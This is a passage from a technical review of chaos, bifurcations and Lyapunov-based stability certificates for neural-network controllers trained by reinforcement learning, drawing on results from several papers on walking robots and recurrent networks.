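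This conclusion comes from two small tasks, and most of the simple controllers were imitations of the deep one, so the controllers differed in more than size. The deep network also had faults. With the semi-implicit scheme and half the time step used in training, the search found a cart-pole trajectory that scored about −396,000 under the penalty that counts velocities. Random testing did not reveal this failure. The ordinary reward over 100 random episodes at the same setting averaged 761, with a standard deviation of only 18. Cyranka and colleagues could not prove the bad trajectory's score because the intervals widened too much over a long simulation of a wide network.

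### The largest Lyapunov exponent

Chaotic motion never repeats, so solving for a closed orbit won't detect it. One estimates the largest Lyapunov exponent instead. If δ(t) is the difference between two nearby trajectories at time t, the exponent is

λ = (1/t) ln( |δ(t)| / |δ(0)| )

in the limit of a very small initial difference and then a very long time. The order of the limits matters. In a bounded loop, the difference can't outgrow the attractor, so for any fixed δ(0) the formula eventually tends toward zero or below, even if the loop is chaotic.

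In practice, one starts two simulations a tiny distance apart, runs them for a few steps, and records the logarithm of the factor by which the distance grew. One then rescales the difference to its original size, keeping its direction, and repeats. The sum of the logarithms divided by the elapsed time estimates λ. One need not guess the most sensitive direction, because the difference turns toward it over time.

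In the one-neuron loop at k = 1.5, errors halve at each step, so the Lyapunov exponent λ is ln 0.5, or about −0.69 per step. As k increases, λ rises to zero at the flip, k = 2, and then becomes negative again. At k = 2.5, where the loop alternates, λ is about −1.4. A negative exponent therefore shows that nearby trajectories converge, but possibly to an unwanted oscillation.

A system with n state variables has n Lyapunov exponents, which can be estimated by following n small displacements and regularly resetting them to be at right angles to each other. The sum of the exponents is the rate at which small volumes grow. Young and Pugeault (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, classify a loop as chaotic if the largest exponent is positive and the sum is negative. A negative sum doesn't guarantee bounded motion. For x' = x and y' = −2y, the sum is −1, but x grows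 without bound from any nonzero start. For a simulated robot on a floor, it is reasonable to assume that the motion is bounded, except for the distance the robot travels.

### Chaos in walking and running policies

Young and Pugeault trained policies with three algorithms (SAC, TD3 and Dreamer V3) on seven simulated control tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, using three random seeds for each combination of algorithm and task. To estimate the exponents, they displaced each state variable by 10⁻⁴, followed the displacements for 1,000 steps, resetting them every 10 steps, and averaged the results over 20 starting states.

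The three simplest tasks were moving a point mass to a target, balancing a pole on a cart, and swinging the pole up. On these, the SAC and TD3 policies had negative largest Lyapunov exponents, while the Dreamer policies had slightly positive ones. The other four tasks used two simulated legged robots, Walker and Cheetah, each with 18 state variables. Policies from every algorithm earned high rewards on these four tasks, but their motion was chaotic. Without control actions, the largest exponent was zero in every task, so the sensitivity to small changes in state came from the feedback between the policy and the simulated system.

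*Physics-Informed Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports a similar split. The exponents, averaged over trained policies from three algorithms, were small and negative on a pendulum, a cart-pole and a reaching arm, but large and positive on an acrobot (a two-link pendulum) and on carts carrying two or three linked poles.

The reward function is a plausible explanation. Balancing a pole at a fixed place constrains the whole state, so the policy has to correct any displacement. The reward for a walking humanoid in the same suite constrains only its speed and the height and angle of its torso. Two runs can differ in the position of every arm and leg and still earn the same reward, so training does little to make the policy bring them back together.

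Young and Pugeault first tried adding a penalty when training Dreamer, which learns a model of its environment to predict future states. They made Dreamer generate three random predictions from the same state and penalized the policy when these disagreed. The exponent fell from 0.169 to 0.065 on Walker Stand but only from 0.161 to 0.141 on Walker Walk, and it rose from 0.015 to 0.024 on the cart-pole swing-up. The exponent remained positive in six of the seven tasks. When they added noise to the observations, the penalty improved rewards in four of the six tasks they tested and made little difference in the other two.

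### Fine-tuning toward one good trajectory

Their second method acts on a policy that is already trained. Young and Pugeault (2026), in *GIFT*, run the policy for 1,000 steps from each of 128 starting states and keep the run with the highest reward as a reference. They then replace the task's reward with a new one and continue training. At each step, the program finds the point on the reference run closest to the current observation and takes the next point on that run as the target. If the policy's next observation is at distance d from the target, the reward is

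1 / ((κd)² + 1), with κ ≈ 2.4

The reward is 1 for an exact match and falls to one half at a distance d of about 0.42. Since d includes every observed variable, the policy now earns more reward by correcting the ones that the original reward ignored.

They tested the method on three Walker and three Humanoid tasks, using SAC and another common algorithm, PPO. The table shows six of the twelve combinations. The maximum reward is 1,000.

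| Algorithm and task | Reward before | Reward after | Exponent before | Exponent after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, Humanoid Walk | 919.6 | 939.7 | 0.1918 | 0.0034 |
| SAC, Humanoid Run | 282.1 | 345.5 | 0.2058 | 0.0040 |
| SAC, Walker Walk | 975.7 | 974.4 | 0.0661 | 0.0047 |
| PPO, Walker Walk | 960.5 | 903.8 | 0.0455 | 0.0526 |
| PPO, Humanoid Stand | 83.5 | 13.3 | 0.0116 | 0.0036 |
| PPO, Humanoid Walk | 27.6 | 3.7 | 0.0117 | 0.0048 |

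With SAC, GIFT cut the exponent by a factor of at least 7 in every task, and by more than 50 in Humanoid Walk and Humanoid Run, with little or no loss of reward. Young and Pugeault describe a reduction of about an order of magnitude for both algorithms, but the PPO results don't support this. Five of the six PPO exponents fell by factors between about 1.3 and 3.2. The sixth, for Walker Walk, rose slightly, with overlapping confidence intervals.

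PPO had also failed to learn the Humanoid tasks before fine-tuning, and its rewards fell further afterward. The best of 128 poor runs is probably still poor, so the method would have trained the policy to repeat a failure. These failing policies had far smaller exponents than the SAC policy that could walk. A robot that has collapsed on the floor is easy to predict, so a low exponent isn't evidence of good control.

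### From exponents to prediction horizons

Converting an exponent into a horizon requires knowing the exponent's unit of time. The GIFT paper does not state the unit, but it defines the loop as a map from one control step to the next, and the 2024 study averaged growth over environment steps. The exponents are therefore rates per control step.

At an average exponential growth rate of λ per step, an initial error of 10⁻⁴ takes ln(10,000)/λ steps to reach size 1. For Humanoid Walk under SAC, that is 9.21/0.1918, or about 48 steps. After GIFT, it is about 2,700 steps, so the error grows only about thirtyfold over the 1,000-step episode. These figures are rough because errors grow unevenly along a trajectory and "size 1" combines angles, velocities and positions.

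The prediction horizon depends only weakly on the initial error. A sensor ten times as accurate would extend the original horizon by only 12 steps, since each tenfold reduction in that error adds ln(10)/λ. For this reason, researchers often quote the Lyapunov time, 1/λ, which does not depend on the initial error. *On Distributional Reinforcement Learning in Chaotic Dynamical Systems* (2026) treats it as the horizon beyond which predictions are no longer meaningful. For the same policy, GIFT lengthened the Lyapunov time from about 5 steps to 294.

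An exponent of 0.0034 is still positive, but it may not indicate chaos. If a walking robot's policy ignores the robot's location, moving the robot a meter along a flat floor shifts its later path by a meter, and that difference neither grows nor shrinks. A regular gait can therefore have a largest exponent of zero, and an estimate from a finite run can come out slightly above zero.

### Does chaos make a controller dangerous?

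A chaotic loop can still be safe, because safety usually requires only that the state stay within some set, for example with the torso above a certain height, and a chaotic attractor can lie entirely inside that set. Young and Pugeault argue that a chaotic loop can't guarantee safe behavior, because nobody can predict its long-run state from an imperfect measurement, but this applies only to details such as where a foot will land 200 steps from now. The SAC humanoid with an exponent of 0.1918 earned 92% of the maximum reward, so on average it must have stayed close to the behavior its designers wanted.

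Chaos matters for safety when some of the trajectories that start close together lead to a fall. In one Walker Walk example, Young and Pugeault changed the starting angle of the torso by 0.0005 degrees. The runs separated after about 50 steps and ended with substantially different total rewards. In a Humanoid Walk example from the GIFT paper, the original policy fell, while the fine-tuned policy stayed upright from the same starting position. In cases like these, a high average reward hides poor runs that start almost exactly where good ones do. The Lyapunov exponent alone can't show whether chaos leads to falls or only to a harmless irregularity in the gait. That requires simulating many slightly different starts and counting the falls.

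It also matters whether the exponent describes the loop or the plant. An open-loop exponent measures how errors grow when the controller plays back a fixed sequence of actions without reacting to them. In Shah, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Bellman Meets Lyapunov*, the reward for a policy is the sum of the positive open-loop exponents, so training seeks out states in which the uncorrected plant is most unstable. Simulated pendulums with up to three links learned to balance upright with no other reward. When Shah and colleagues added a reward for forward speed, walking robots learned to run and hop upright. With the speed reward alone, they bounced and scooted along the ground. Standing is useful because it is precarious, and a good policy supplies the corrections that the plant lacks. A large open-loop exponent is therefore compatible with a stable closed loop. (Chaos in the closed loop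 has a separate cost during training, where it can make the objective fractal.)

### Maps of finite-time exponents

The largest exponent is a single average, so it does not show which starting states are sensitive. A finite-time exponent does. For each starting state, one finds the largest factor s by which the loop stretches a small displacement over T steps, and computes

σ = (1/T) ln s

Plotting σ over the starting states produces a map whose ridges separate starts with different outcomes. Krishna, Brunton and Song (2023), in *Finite Time Lyapunov Exponent Analysis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning*, made such maps for simulated vehicles steering toward a goal through moving fluid. The ridges divided the fluid into regions from which trips incurred similar total penalties, and they shifted when the planning horizon or the penalty for using propulsion changed. An operator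 could use such a map to choose where to release a vehicle.

Nasir and Zenati (2025), in *A Dynamical Systems Framework for Reinforcement Learning Safety and Robustness Verification*, applied the idea to learned policies in grid mazes and standard control tasks. They interpret high exponents next to an obstacle as a safety barrier that the policy has learned, and average them into a score. This interpretation is doubtful. A high exponent shows that neighboring starts end far apart, perhaps because one path passes left of the obstacle and the other passes right. It does not show that either path avoids the obstacle. In their maze of scattered blocks, the score was 0.0845 before training and 0.0807 after 1,200 episodes, so it did not distinguish a trained policy from an untrained one.

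They also derived a guarantee that a displacement within a convex region grows by at most e^(σ_max·T) over T steps if σ never exceeds σ_max there. For a pendulum policy, σ_max was about 0.716 over 20 steps, which allows growth by a factor of 1.65 million. Keeping the final error below 0.05 then requires an initial error below 3 × 10⁻⁸, far smaller than any realistic sensor error. In simulation, the same policy brought the pendulum upright from every start they examined. The bound is weak because it applies the largest σ in the region to every step. It also isn't fully rigorous, because they computed σ on a grid and could have missed a larger value between the points.

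Their search for unwanted attractors was more informative. They simulated trajectories from many starting states, recorded where they ended up, and restarted the simulation from each place outside the goal where trajectories had collected, to distinguish traps from places that trajectories merely pass through. For a published lunar lander policy, Nasir and Zenati found two large regions away from the landing pad where trajectories collected, and trajectories restarted there did not reach the pad. However, the lander has eight state variables, and they varied only its horizontal and vertical starting position and set the other six to zero. Finding no traps in a search like this would not rule out traps elsewhere in the state space.

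### Oscillations in a policy's memory

*Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* found closed orbits in the memory of recurrent policies, and these orbits may be part of how the policies work. Each policy repeatedly attempted the same level of a maze or simple video game, keeping its memory when the environment reset after each attempt. The study measured finite-time exponents for the policy and environment together over 1,000 steps, and reports them for three combinations of network, task and training method. In all three, the exponents were mostly negative for trained policies and positive for randomly initialized networks.

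An intervention showed that the orbits affected behavior. The researchers inserted memory states from an orbit that solved the maze into a policy that had not yet explored it. They kept only the few dimensions most closely related to the route and randomized the rest. The policy then settled on the best route after about 50 steps instead of about 250. When they randomized only those dimensions, the advantage disappeared.

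These policies converged while the walking policies diverged, but the tasks were very different. Each reset returns the environment to the same starting state, which erases any physical difference between two runs and also gives the memory a regular, repeating input. A walking robot has no such resets within an episode. The study covers only tasks with repeated episodes, so it doesn't show whether a recurrent policy that runs without resets would settle onto a cycle or become chaotic.

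## Can a small change to the weights change behavior abruptly?

Training and fine-tuning change a policy's weights, and each weight is a parameter of the closed loop, like a payload or a sampling rate. If W₀ holds the weights before an update and W₁ the weights after it, then W₀ + s(W₁ − W₀) moves in a straight line from old to new as s goes from 0 to 1. An engineer can therefore look for bifurcations in the single parameter s, even though the policy may have a million weights.

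The effect of crossing a bifurcation depends on its type. In the one-neuron loop with a = 1, b = 5 and ten readings a second, k is half the input weight w, so the flip occurs at w = 4. An update that raises w from 3.9 to 4.1 makes the target unstable, but the loop alternates only about 0.07 units to either side of it. A fold can have a much larger effect, and a network with memory can contain folds even if the plant has none.

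### Folds in recurrent networks

Doya (1991), in *A Study of Learning Algorithms for Continuous-Time Recurrent Neural Networks*, used gradient descent to train networks to produce rhythms and other patterns in time. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the slope of the loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce. It assumes that the loss varies smoothly with the weights, but this assumption fails at a fold or a subcritical Hopf bifurcation, where the network's output jumps. In Doya's simulations, the error sometimes rose abruptly during training.

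Doya argued that training usually can't avoid bifurcation points, even though they fill no volume in the space of weights. A network with small random weights typically has a single equilibrium, and it has to cross a bifurcation to gain the multiple stable states or sustained oscillation that a useful network may need. In the worst case, training never converges.

A single neuron that feeds back on itself is enough to show the problem. Rehmer and Kroll (2022), in *The effect of the forget gate on bifurcation boundaries and dynamics*, analyzed the network

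x(t+1) = tanh(wx(t) + c)

where c is a constant called the bias. With w = 2, the neuron has two stable states as long as c lies between about −0.533 and 0.533. At c = −0.53, the upper state is at 0.74. At c = −0.54 it no longer exists, and the neuron ends up at −0.99. If a policy used this neuron to remember which way to turn, a change of 0.01 in one weight would reverse the turn.

The reversal takes time. Starting from 0.74, the neuron's output is still 0.65 after 20 steps and reaches zero only after 30. A loss computed over 20-step sequences would therefore barely change at the fold.

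Rehmer and Kroll found large gradients along the bifurcation boundaries and small ones elsewhere. In one run, the best value of w was about 0.53, and they started training at w = 1.02, close to the bifurcation at w = 1. The large gradient moved the weights into a region where the gradient was small, and the weights took many iterations to return. They also tested about 24 million combinations of weights and biases for two-neuron networks. Roughly 40% lay outside the region with a single, globally stable equilibrium.

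They also studied gated networks, which mix a fraction z of the old state into the new one. Gating moves the flip from w = −1 to w = −(1+z)/(1−z). With the usual initial gate settings, this is about −6.4 or −15.8, which training is unlikely to reach. They suggest this helps explain why gated networks are easier to train. However, with zero bias, gating does not move the boundary at w = 1.

Large gradients and bifurcations do not always coincide. *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks* (2012) points out that a bifurcation can occur without affecting the states the network visits. A change of weights that moves the state from one region of attraction to another is enough to make the gradient explode. Fine-tuning could therefore create an unwanted attractor without affecting the loss, and no one would notice it until a disturbance pushed the control loop into it.

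### Exploding and vanishing gradients

Eisenmann, Monfared and colleagues (2023), in *Bifurcations and loss jumps in RNN training*, proved which bifurcations make gradients explode or vanish in a class of recurrent ReLU networks. With one unit, such a network is

z(t+1) = az(t) + w·max(z(t), 0) + h

Its slope is a when z is negative and a + w when z is positive. If h = −1 and z is negative, the network settles at −10 for a = 0.9 and at −100 for a = 0.99. The equilibrium is a hundred times more sensitive to a at the second setting than at the first. As a reaches 1, the equilibrium goes to infinity in a degenerate transcritical bifurcation, and for a above 1, z diverges.

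A border collision occurs when a = 0.5, w = −2 and h increases through zero. While h is negative, the network settles at 2h, where the multiplier is 0.5. Once h is positive, the equilibrium is on the other side of the kink. Its multiplier there is −1.5, so it is unstable, and the network alternates between about 0.86h and −0.29h.

| Bifurcation | What happens to the equilibrium or cycle | Gradient of the loss |
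|---|---|---|
| Degenerate transcritical | Goes to infinity as an eigenvalue approaches +1 | Grows without limit |
| Border collision | Reaches a kink, then changes its behavior or vanishes | Shrinks to zero |
| Degenerate flip | An eigenvalue reaches −1 as a two-step cycle meets a kink | Shrinks to zero |

In the one-unit border-collision example, the equilibrium's sensitivity to a shrinks to zero near the kink, because a multiplies z, which is approaching zero. But its sensitivity to the bias h stays at 2 right up to the kink, so training that adjusts h still receives a signal.

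To illustrate the link between bifurcations and jumps in the loss, Eisenmann and colleagues trained two weights of a small network to reproduce a 16-step cycle. The bifurcation curves ran along the cliffs in the loss, and the loss jumped when training crossed a curve. Eisenmann and colleagues also cite earlier work by Ribeiro and colleagues, who looked for a link between bifurcations and jumps in performance but did not find one.

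### An exact search for cycles

To locate these bifurcations, Eisenmann and colleagues developed SCYFI, an algorithm that finds equilibria and cycles of ReLU networks exactly. Each unit is either on (positive) or off, so M units divide the state space into 2^M regions, and the network is linear within each region. To look for a cycle of k steps, SCYFI picks a region for each step and solves the resulting linear equations for the states. If every state lies in the region picked for it, the cycle is real. If not, SCYFI tries again with the regions where the states do lie, and after too many failures it restarts from a random choice of regions.

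In the one-unit example with h = 1, guessing that the unit is "off" gives z = 2, which is positive, so the guess is wrong. Guessing "on" gives z = 0.4, which is consistent with the guess. Repeating the search at neighboring weight settings, or at successive points in training, shows where a cycle appears, disappears or changes stability.

An exhaustive search would have to check up to 2^(Mk) combinations of regions, but SCYFI needed far fewer. In two-unit networks, the number it checked before finding a cycle grew linearly with the cycle's length. In larger networks with a known equilibrium, the number usually grew no faster than polynomially with the number of units.

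Eisenmann and colleagues proved that the search takes at most linear time under certain conditions, which include a limit on the size of the weights. But that limit makes the network bring any two states closer together at each step, so it has one equilibrium and no other cycles. For networks with more cycles, the evidence for the search's speed is empirical, and a search that stops after finitely many restarts can miss a cycle.

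The largest worked example was a model of a rodent brain cell, trained on recordings of the cell's voltage. It had 6 state variables, 20 ReLU units, 272 parameters and about a million linear regions. SCYFI found a stable 39-step cycle that corresponded to the cell's spiking. An exhaustive search for a cycle of that length could require checking about 10^235 combinations of regions.

SCYFI also traced one of the jumps in this model's training loss to a degenerate transcritical bifurcation. Just before the jump, the model's output resembled the recording. At the bifurcation, the output diverged toward minus infinity. The study measured both the training loss and the behavior of the network running on its own, but the network did not control a plant. A closed loop has the form that SCYFI needs only if the plant is piecewise linear too. The integrator in the one-neuron loop is piecewise linear,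 but a quadrotor is not, because its thrust changes direction as it tilts.

A training method called generalized teacher forcing can prevent the exploding gradients. At each step, it mixes the network's state with one inferred from the data, which gets weight α. If the network can stretch distances by at most a factor of r > 1 in one step, any α between 1 − 1/r and 1 rules out the degenerate transcritical bifurcation during training. For r = 1.25, any α between 0.2 and 1 is enough. A deployed network runs without this correction, so the theorem does not show that it is far from a bifurcation.

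### When the return is fractal

A small update can also change a policy's score abruptly without a bifurcation. In *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization*, Wang, Herbert and Gao (2023) studied the discounted return, which multiplies the reward or cost t steps ahead by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1, often 0.99.

Suppose an update changes the weights by a small amount δ. In a loop with largest Lyapunov exponent λ, the old and new trajectories separate roughly as δe^(λt), while the discount shrinks as γ^t. If λ is below −ln γ, the discount wins, and the change in return is at most proportional to δ. A function with this property is Lipschitz. (Wang and colleagues write out this case for a change in the starting state, but the same reasoning applies to the weights.)

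If λ is above −ln γ, the trajectories are fully separated after about ln(1/δ)/λ steps. The discount factor at that time is δ^α, where

α = −ln γ / λ

The return can therefore change by up to a constant times δ^α, where α is the Hölder exponent. When α is below 1, the return may have no gradient.

For γ = 0.99, the threshold is about 0.010. The SAC policy that walked a simulated humanoid had an exponent of 0.19, which gives a Hölder exponent of about 0.05. Making an update 1,000 times smaller therefore lowers the limit on the change in return by only about 31%, and halving the limit would require an update about 500,000 times smaller. For such a policy, knowing that an update was small barely helps predict how much the return from a given start could change.

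The limit describes the worst case, and the actual change may be much smaller. For example, if every state has the same reward, the return is constant no matter how chaotic the loop is.

A large change in return also doesn't necessarily mean that the loop's long-run behavior has changed. Adding a bias β to one of Wang and colleagues' examples gives s(t+1) = 1.2s(t) + β, with s capped at ±1 and a cost of |s| per step. If β = 0 and the state starts at exactly 0, it stays there and the total cost is zero. With β = 10⁻⁶, the state drifts away and reaches 1 after 67 steps, for a discounted cost of about 54 out of a possible 100. But the equilibrium was already unstable when β was 0. Almost any other starting state would have led to +1 or −1, so the instability didn't show only because the state started at exactly 0.

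Wang and colleagues drew network weights at random, moved them slightly along the estimated gradient, and recorded the return. On a pendulum, the return was smooth. On an acrobot, with a discount factor of 0.9, they estimated a Hölder exponent of 0.43. On a simulated hopping robot, the return changed almost linearly at a discount factor of 0.8, began to roughen at 0.9, and looked completely non-smooth at 0.99. These results concern the returns of untrained policies, not training loss or the behavior of a trained controller.

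The return can be a fractal function of the weights only over an infinite horizon. Over a finite horizon, a smooth control loop has a smooth return, but its gradients can be too steep to use. With a Lyapunov exponent of 0.19 per step, a tiny difference grows by a factor of about 180 million in 100 steps.

Random exploration during training makes the problem milder because it averages the return over many slightly different actions. *Mollification Effects of Policy Gradient Methods* (2024) shows that this smoothing can also erase a narrow peak in the return around the best policy, so the amount of randomness needs careful balancing. Engineers often switch exploration off at deployment, as with the policy that damped the vibrating cylinders. The deployed policy's return may then depend on the weights much less smoothly than the return that training optimized.

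It is therefore better to compare an updated policy with the old one over many starting states than over a single run. *On Distributional Reinforcement Learning in Chaotic Dynamical Systems* gives some support for this, but only by analogy, because its theorem does not cover changes to the weights. It proves that the distribution of returns varies smoothly with the starting state if the distribution of next states also varies smoothly enough relative to the discount. Sensor noise and other randomness can make this condition hold, but the condition fails for a fully observed chaotic system with no randomness.

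### Training loss can hide instability

A jump in training loss doesn't necessarily affect the finished controller, since training may recover. The loss can also improve while the closed loop performs worse. In *Learning Dynamics of RNNs in Closed-Loop Environments*, Ger and Barak (2025) measured both loss and closed-loop performance on a task that required bringing a moving mass to rest at a target using only measurements of its position. They trained one recurrent network of 100 neurons on the task itself, in episodes of 50 steps. They trained an identical network by imitation, giving it random inputs and training it to reproduce the outputs of a network that could already do the task.

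The imitator's training loss fell by roughly a factor of ten. But when Ger and Barak connected the imitator to the mass at different points in training, its control error fell at first, then rose to a sharp peak, and later fell by four orders of magnitude. The training loss improved only slightly during that last fall, so it gave little indication of whether the network could control the mass.

The network trained in the loop went through three stages. At first it pushed the mass toward the target in proportion to the distance, ignoring velocity. If g is the strength of this push, the loop's main eigenvalues are 1 ± i√g, which lie outside the unit circle for every positive g, so the loop is unstable. This instability is easy to miss in short episodes. With g = 0.01, the oscillation grows by only 28% over a 50-step episode, but it would grow about 145-fold over 1,000 steps.

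The loss then stayed on a plateau while the network learned to infer velocity from successive positions. The plateau ended when the main eigenvalues entered the unit circle, a Neimark–Sacker crossing in the stabilizing direction. In Ger and Barak's simplified loop, these eigenvalues are inside the circle only when the strength of the response to velocity, k₂, exceeds the strength of the response to position, k₁. In the third stage, the network learned to bring the mass to the target quickly and without oscillation.

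The loss did not jump when the loop became stable, even though the loop's long-run behavior had changed completely. Ger and Barak also found that training on shorter episodes pushed the eigenvalues outward, because it rewarded quick corrections over long-term stability. Fine-tuning a barely stable controller on short episodes could therefore destabilize it while lowering its training loss. They derived their equations for a linear network with a simplified memory, but the tanh network went through the same stages in simulation.

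### Training collapse

Training is itself a dynamical system, whose state consists of the weights and the optimizer's memory, and it can become unstable too. In the simplest case, the loss is cw²/2 for a single weight w, and gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies w by 1 − ηc at each step. The weight converges if ηc is between 0 and 2 and undergoes a flip at 2, as the one-neuron loop does at k = 2. If ηc is normally 0.5, a tenfold increase in the learning rate makes each step multiply w by −4, so ten steps enlarge the error about a millionfold. Practical optimizers limit their steps, so they usually fail less dramatically.

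In *Training instability in deep learning follows low-dimensional dynamical principles*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained controllers for HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, and multiplied the learning rate by ten for ten steps, 30% of the way through training. PPO's performance collapsed and did not recover after the learning rate returned to normal. SAC and TD3, which had performed about as well before the spike, continued to learn.

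A plausible reason is that PPO learns from data collected by its current policy, so a ruined policy collects poor data to relearn from. SAC and TD3 could also draw on up to a million stored steps of earlier experience. Across the experiments, training often recovered from early disturbances, but late ones frequently caused permanent collapse.

Zhang and colleagues measured performance during training, not the stability of a finished controller. They interpret the collapses in performance as crossings of a shared instability boundary, but they did not compute a bifurcation. They also report that a combined summary of gradients, losses and optimizer statistics drifted before performance collapsed. They found this drift by looking back after the collapses, so it is unclear whether an engineer could have used it to stop a run in time.

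## Can a Lyapunov function certify a neural controller?

Continuation, evolutionary search and simulation can find faults in a control loop, but a fault may exist even if they find none. A Lyapunov function can prove that a region contains no such fault. It assigns a number V to every state, and if V falls along every trajectory that stays in the region, the loop can't settle anywhere in that region except at the target. The proof doesn't require solving for any trajectories.

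### Lyapunov's conditions

Put the target at x = 0 and write the closed loop as x' = f(x). Bechihi and Kapnopoulos (2025), in *Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems*, give the standard conditions on a region D around the target:

V(0) = 0

V(x) > 0 for every other x in D

∇V(x)·f(x) < 0 for every other x in D

The gradient ∇V is the vector of V's slopes, so ∇V·f is the rate at which V changes as the state moves. For a discrete-time loop x(t+1) = F(x(t)), the last condition becomes V(F(x)) < V(x).

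These conditions don't guarantee that all of D is in the region of attraction, because a trajectory can leave D while V is still falling. We therefore choose a level c such that the states with V ≤ c form a bounded set inside D. This sublevel set is forward invariant, meaning that trajectories starting in it stay in it, because V would have to rise above c for them to leave. All of these trajectories converge to the target. Raising c enlarges the certified region until the region reaches a state where V does not fall.

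For the one-neuron loop, x(t+1) = x(t) − k tanh(x(t)), try V = x². In one step V changes by

(x − k tanh(x))² − x² = −k tanh(x) · (2x − k tanh(x))

For positive x and k, this is negative exactly when 2x > k tanh(x). Since tanh(x) is smaller than x, V falls for every positive x if k is below 2, and by symmetry for every negative x. Every level c is allowed, which confirms that the loop returns from every starting state. The argument also works at k = 2, where the multiplier is −1 and the eigenvalue test is inconclusive.

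At k = 2.5, the inequality 2x > 2.5 tanh(x) holds only for x above 0.89. V decreases when |x| is above 0.89, stays constant when x alternates between 0.89 and −0.89, and increases when |x| is below 0.89.

A failed condition is seldom this informative, since it may only mean that V was a poor choice. For example, a loop that replaces x by 0.5x + 2y and y by 0.5y at each step is stable, because both eigenvalues are 0.5. Yet the state (0, 1) goes to (2, 0.5), so x² + y² rises from 1 to 4.25. The function x² + 10y² falls at every step, which proves stability. Theory guarantees that a stable system has some suitable V, but it usually doesn't show how to construct one, as *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami, 2026) points out.

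### From one model to a range of parameters

If a single V meets the conditions on the same region D for every value of a parameter p in some range, the target equilibrium is stable throughout that range. D can contain no other equilibrium or cycle, because V decreases along every other trajectory in D and so cannot return to an earlier value. This rules out a fold, Hopf or flip bifurcation of the target equilibrium inside the range. It also keeps the range some distance from any subcritical Hopf bifurcation, because the unstable cycle that shrinks onto the equilibrium would have to enter D first.

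In the one-neuron loop, checking two values of k is enough to certify the whole range between them. For any fixed x, the new value of V, (x − k tanh(x))², is a convex function of k, so it is largest at one end of the range. If V falls at k = 0.5 and at k = 1.9, it falls for every k in between. Because V is the same function for every k, the loop still converges if k changes within the range from one step to the next. A continuation diagram can't show this, because it holds k fixed at each point.

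The argument holds only if the equilibrium stays in one place. If it moves with the parameter, as in Ashwin and colleagues' example of rate-induced tipping, no single V can be zero at all of the equilibrium's positions.

Wei and colleagues propose the same approach for neural controllers with uncertain parameters. Training would add a penalty when V does not decrease at the worst parameter value. If the dynamics depend linearly on the parameters, verifying the corners of the parameter range is enough. Otherwise the verifier has to search over the parameters as well as the states, which makes the problem larger.

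A certificate for one fixed model does not show how close that model is to instability. At k = 1.99, V = x² falls everywhere and the certified region is the whole line, just as at k = 1, but a gain 1% higher would make the target unstable. The rate at which V falls is a better guide. Near the target, each step multiplies V by (1 − k)², so V loses 19% per step at k = 1.9 but only 2% at k = 1.99. An engineer who wants a margin against instability can require V to fall by at least a fixed fraction at every step.

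The model can also leave out the mechanism that causes the failure. In the continuous-time version of the one-neuron loop, V = y² falls at every positive gain, but that proof doesn't cover the flip that sampling causes. Several of the certificates below have the same gap because they are for continuous-time loops, while a deployed network acts at intervals.

In *Learning Neural Controllers for Nonlinear Systems from Data*, Hu, Liu and Wang (2026) address uncertainty about the plant. They assume that its equations are a weighted sum of known functions and estimate the weights from recorded motion. When the recordings contain errors, many sets of weights fit the data, so they derive conditions under which V falls for every set that fits. These conditions account for measurement errors, but not for a payload attached after the data were recorded.

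### Quadratic constraints

Deciding stability is NP-hard even for a control loop with a single neuron, so practical methods restrict the plant, the form of the Lyapunov function V or the number of states. *Stability Analysis using Quadratic Constraints for Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Yin, Seiler and Arcak, 2020) replaces each neuron's response with simple bounds and looks for a quadratic V.

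The graph of tanh(v) lies between two lines through the origin, one with slope 0 and the other with slope 1. If v stays between −2 and 2, the lower slope can be raised to tanh(2)/2, about 0.48. With α and β for the two slopes and w for the neuron's output, this sector bound is

(w − αv)(βv − w) ≥ 0

In the one-neuron loop, the bound means tanh(x) = sx for some s between α and β, so the next state is (1 − ks)x. With α = 0, the bound allows s = 0, which would leave the state and V unchanged, so the proof fails even at k = 1. With α = 0.48, the factor 1 − ks lies strictly between −1 and 1 for every k between 0 and 2, which proves convergence from every start with |x| ≤ 2.

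For a larger network, Yin and colleagues set V = xᵀPx, where P is an unknown matrix, and measure x from the equilibrium. Every neuron contributes a sector expression that can't be negative. The computer looks for P and a nonnegative multiplier λᵢ for each neuron i such that

(change in V) + Σ λᵢ · (sector expression of neuron i) < 0

whenever x is not zero. The added terms are never negative, so the change in V has to be. Because P and the multipliers enter linearly, this is a semidefinite program, an optimization over matrices for which good solvers exist.

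The sector bounds hold only while each neuron's input stays within its assumed range, so a further condition requires every state in the ellipsoid V ≤ 1 to keep the inputs within range. The engineer chooses the range for the first layer, and interval arithmetic computes the ranges for later layers from it. A wider range allows a larger ellipsoid but loosens the sector bounds, so the solver may find no certificate.

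The basic theorem requires a linear plant, but a second theorem allows perturbations, which can represent a nonlinearity, unmodeled dynamics or a time delay. Yin and colleagues used the method on networks trained to stabilize an inverted pendulum and to control a vehicle's sideways motion with an uncertain actuator. Excluding a bifurcation requires covering a whole family of plants, and such a proof does. But the proof must also hold for every response that fits between the sector lines, not just tanh, so a stable loop can fail the test because another response within those bounds would destabilize it.

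### Sums of squares

A ReLU network needs no such approximation. As Detailleur, Ducard and Onder (2025), in *Improved Sum-of-Squares Stability Verification of Neural-Network-Based Controllers*, explain, the output y of a ReLU unit with input v is the only number that satisfies

y ≥ 0, y ≥ v, y(y − v) = 0

The equation forces y to be either 0 or v, and the inequalities make it the larger of the two. If the plant's equations are also polynomials, polynomial constraints describe the entire loop exactly. The solver then looks for a polynomial V whose decrease at each step equals a sum of squared polynomials plus terms that the constraints keep nonnegative. A sum of squares can't be negative, so finding such a V completes the proof. This search is again a semidefinite program. V may depend on the neurons' outputs as well as the state, so its slope can change abruptly where the network's does.

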